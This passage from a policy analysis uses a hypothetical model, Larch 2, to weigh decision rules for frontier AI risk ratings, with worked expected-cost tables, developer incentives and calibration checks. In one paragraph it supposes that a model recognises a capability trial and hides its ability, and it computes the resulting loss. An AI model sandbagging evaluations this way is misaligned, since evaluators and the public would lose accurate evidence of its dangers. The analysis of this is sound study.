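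A reader of the one-line version can't tell whether "low" means 6% or 0.01%, whether it assumes safeguards, or whether anyone has tried the model in a laboratory. The longer version would take little extra work, because a developer that met STREAM would already have written up the grounds, the disagreement and the results that would change its conclusion. It would only have to add the probability and the confidence level.

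The word "low" in the second row is the least informative part of the table and the part readers are most likely to mistake for a low probability. It is mainly useful because a policy can specify what a developer must do when confidence is low.

### Three decision rules

To compare rules, suppose that the stronger safeguards cost the developer 10 units a year, mostly because they block legitimate requests. If Larch 2 is capable, the safeguards prevent a loss of 100 units a year. The policy's 10% limit is the ratio of that cost to that loss. The trial costs 0.5 units.

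| Rule | What the developer does with Larch 2 | Expected cost over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the probability alone | Releases it without the stronger safeguards, because 6% is below 10% | 6 |
| Treat low confidence as a crossed threshold | Keeps the stronger safeguards on all year | 10 |
| Let low confidence trigger testing | Uses the stronger safeguards for two months, runs the trial, then decides | 4.35 |

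The last figure has four parts. Two months of safeguards cost 1.67 units and the trial costs 0.5. The trial has a 14.2% chance of being positive, and keeping the safeguards for the other ten months would then cost 8.33 units, which adds 1.18 on average. If the trial is negative, the developer removes the safeguards, and the remaining chance that the trial missed a dangerous model adds 1 unit.

Nearly all of the advantage comes from the trial. Running it without the temporary safeguards would lower the expected cost to about 3.7 units, because at a 6% probability, two months of safeguards cost 1.67 units and prevent an expected loss of 1 unit. To minimize expected cost, the developer should test Larch 2 and leave the safeguards off until the result is in. The best argument for using them anyway is that they give the developer a reason to finish the trial.

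**Acting on the probability alone** is the simplest rule, and it works well when no further test is possible. But it needs a stated limit, and few companies have a clear one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable meaning, so there is no way to tell whether a probability of 6% should trigger action.

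**Treating low confidence as a crossed threshold** adds little when safeguards are cheap, because the probability alone usually justifies them. If Larch 2's safeguards cost 3 units a year, the limit would fall to 3%, and the 6% probability would already exceed it. When safeguards are expensive, the rule is wasteful, because assessors have low confidence about many models and would have to treat them all as dangerous.

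**Letting low confidence trigger testing** resembles a proposal in *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026). Under the proposal, an organisation sets a confidence threshold beforehand, higher when more is at stake, and takes an action only if its confidence that the evidence warrants the action exceeds that threshold. Otherwise, it gathers more evidence, puts off the decision or adds other controls. Srivastava and Sah compare this requirement to "guilty beyond reasonable doubt", which is a standard for the evidence and not a probability that the defendant did it.

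Srivastava and Sah leave open how to measure this confidence. Delaying a decision also has consequences, since a model that is already public stays in use. A policy therefore has to specify what happens during the delay. In the Larch 2 example, the stronger safeguards stay on.

If a model could recognise the trial and hide its ability, so that a positive result was no more likely for a capable model than for a harmless one, the testing rule would lead to a loss of 7.17 units, more than releasing the model straight away. For open-weight models, the temporary safeguard has to be a delay in release, because a developer can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded.

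### Profiting from not testing

A developer could use "low confidence" as an excuse, admitting that its evidence is thin and then releasing the model anyway. It might also avoid a trial because the result could be expensive. The decision rule largely determines whether these choices save the developer money. The table shows the developer's expected costs over a year, assuming it pays for the safeguards and the trial while the public bears any harm.

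| Rule | If it skips the trial | If it runs the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the probability alone | 0 | 1.68 |
| Let low confidence trigger testing | 10 | 3.35 |

A self-interested developer would skip the trial if the policy depended only on the probability. If low confidence kept the safeguards in place until the trial ended, the developer would save 6.65 units by running it. Treating low confidence as a crossed threshold has the same effect, as long as good evidence lets the developer remove the safeguards.

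A developer could still cheat by calling weak evidence strong, or by running a trial so poor that a negative result was almost guaranteed. To prevent the first, a policy could define each confidence level by a checklist that, for example, allows no rating above "low" without a practical trial. To prevent the second, the developer could register the trial's design in advance and run the same trial on a model known to have the capability. An outside evaluator could check both.

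These safeguards against cheating work only if somebody enforces them. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often leave major decisions open with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", and that most lack independent oversight of safety decisions. The EU code should in principle reward good testing, because a developer with weaker evidence needs a larger safety margin. Without a minimum margin, though, a developer with weak evidence could still choose a very small one.

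### Counting caution twice

Several people may each allow for the same weakness without knowing that others have done so. Suppose the raw results for Larch 2 suggest a probability of 2%, and the assessors triple it to 6% because they expect an elicitation gap. An executive then sees "low confidence" and halves the limit from 10% to 5% for the same reason. Larch 2 fails, although it would have passed with either adjustment alone (6% against a limit of 10%, or 2% against a limit of 5%).

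If the assessors give both figures, as Anthropic could for its ratings, executives can see that the 6% already includes the allowance and leave the limit unchanged. They may well have other reasons to change it, because the EU code's safety margin also covers improvements in the model after the assessment and attackers getting around safeguards. The assessors of Larch 2 included neither in their 6%.

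The testing rule avoids most of this problem because it uses probability to set the long-term safeguards and confidence to decide whether to run another test. The temporary safeguards do add some caution. On the figures above, their burden exceeds the loss they prevent by 0.67 units, but they give the developer a reason to finish testing.

### Ratings without a record

Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecast. If a forecaster's predictions of sun have been right 19 times out of 20, people can be 95% confident in the next one. AI assessors have no such record because catastrophes are rare and models change within months. If nobody misuses Larch 2, assessors still won't know whether "6%, low confidence" was a good assessment.

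Assessors can build a track record from events that happen sooner. The finding on Larch 2 implies a 14% chance that the trial will be positive, which anyone can compare with the result two months later. One result proves little, and even ten negative results in a row would be unsurprising, since the chance of that is about 22% if 14% was right every time. The chance of 20 in a row is only about 5%, so after such a run people could reasonably suspect that the assessors were exaggerating the danger.

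The confidence ratings need a different check: estimates with low confidence should change more after new tests than estimates with high confidence. An auditor could record each probability before and after the next major test and compare the average change at each confidence level. If "low" estimates moved by 12 percentage points on average and "high" ones by 2, the ratings would be useful. If both moved by 7, developers would have little reason to keep the ratings.

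This check has weaknesses too. Developers may choose to retest the models they are most worried about, or the ones they expect to pass, so the auditor would need to select some models at random. An estimate can also stay the same because the new test has the same flaws as the old one, so tests by outside groups would be the best check.

The EU's AI Office is well placed to keep such a record because it receives almost entirely unredacted reports from several developers, along with updates and an explanation of each change. Developers who follow the code must already account for the historical accuracy of similar assessments in their safety margins, but they can't do this properly until somebody has measured that accuracy.
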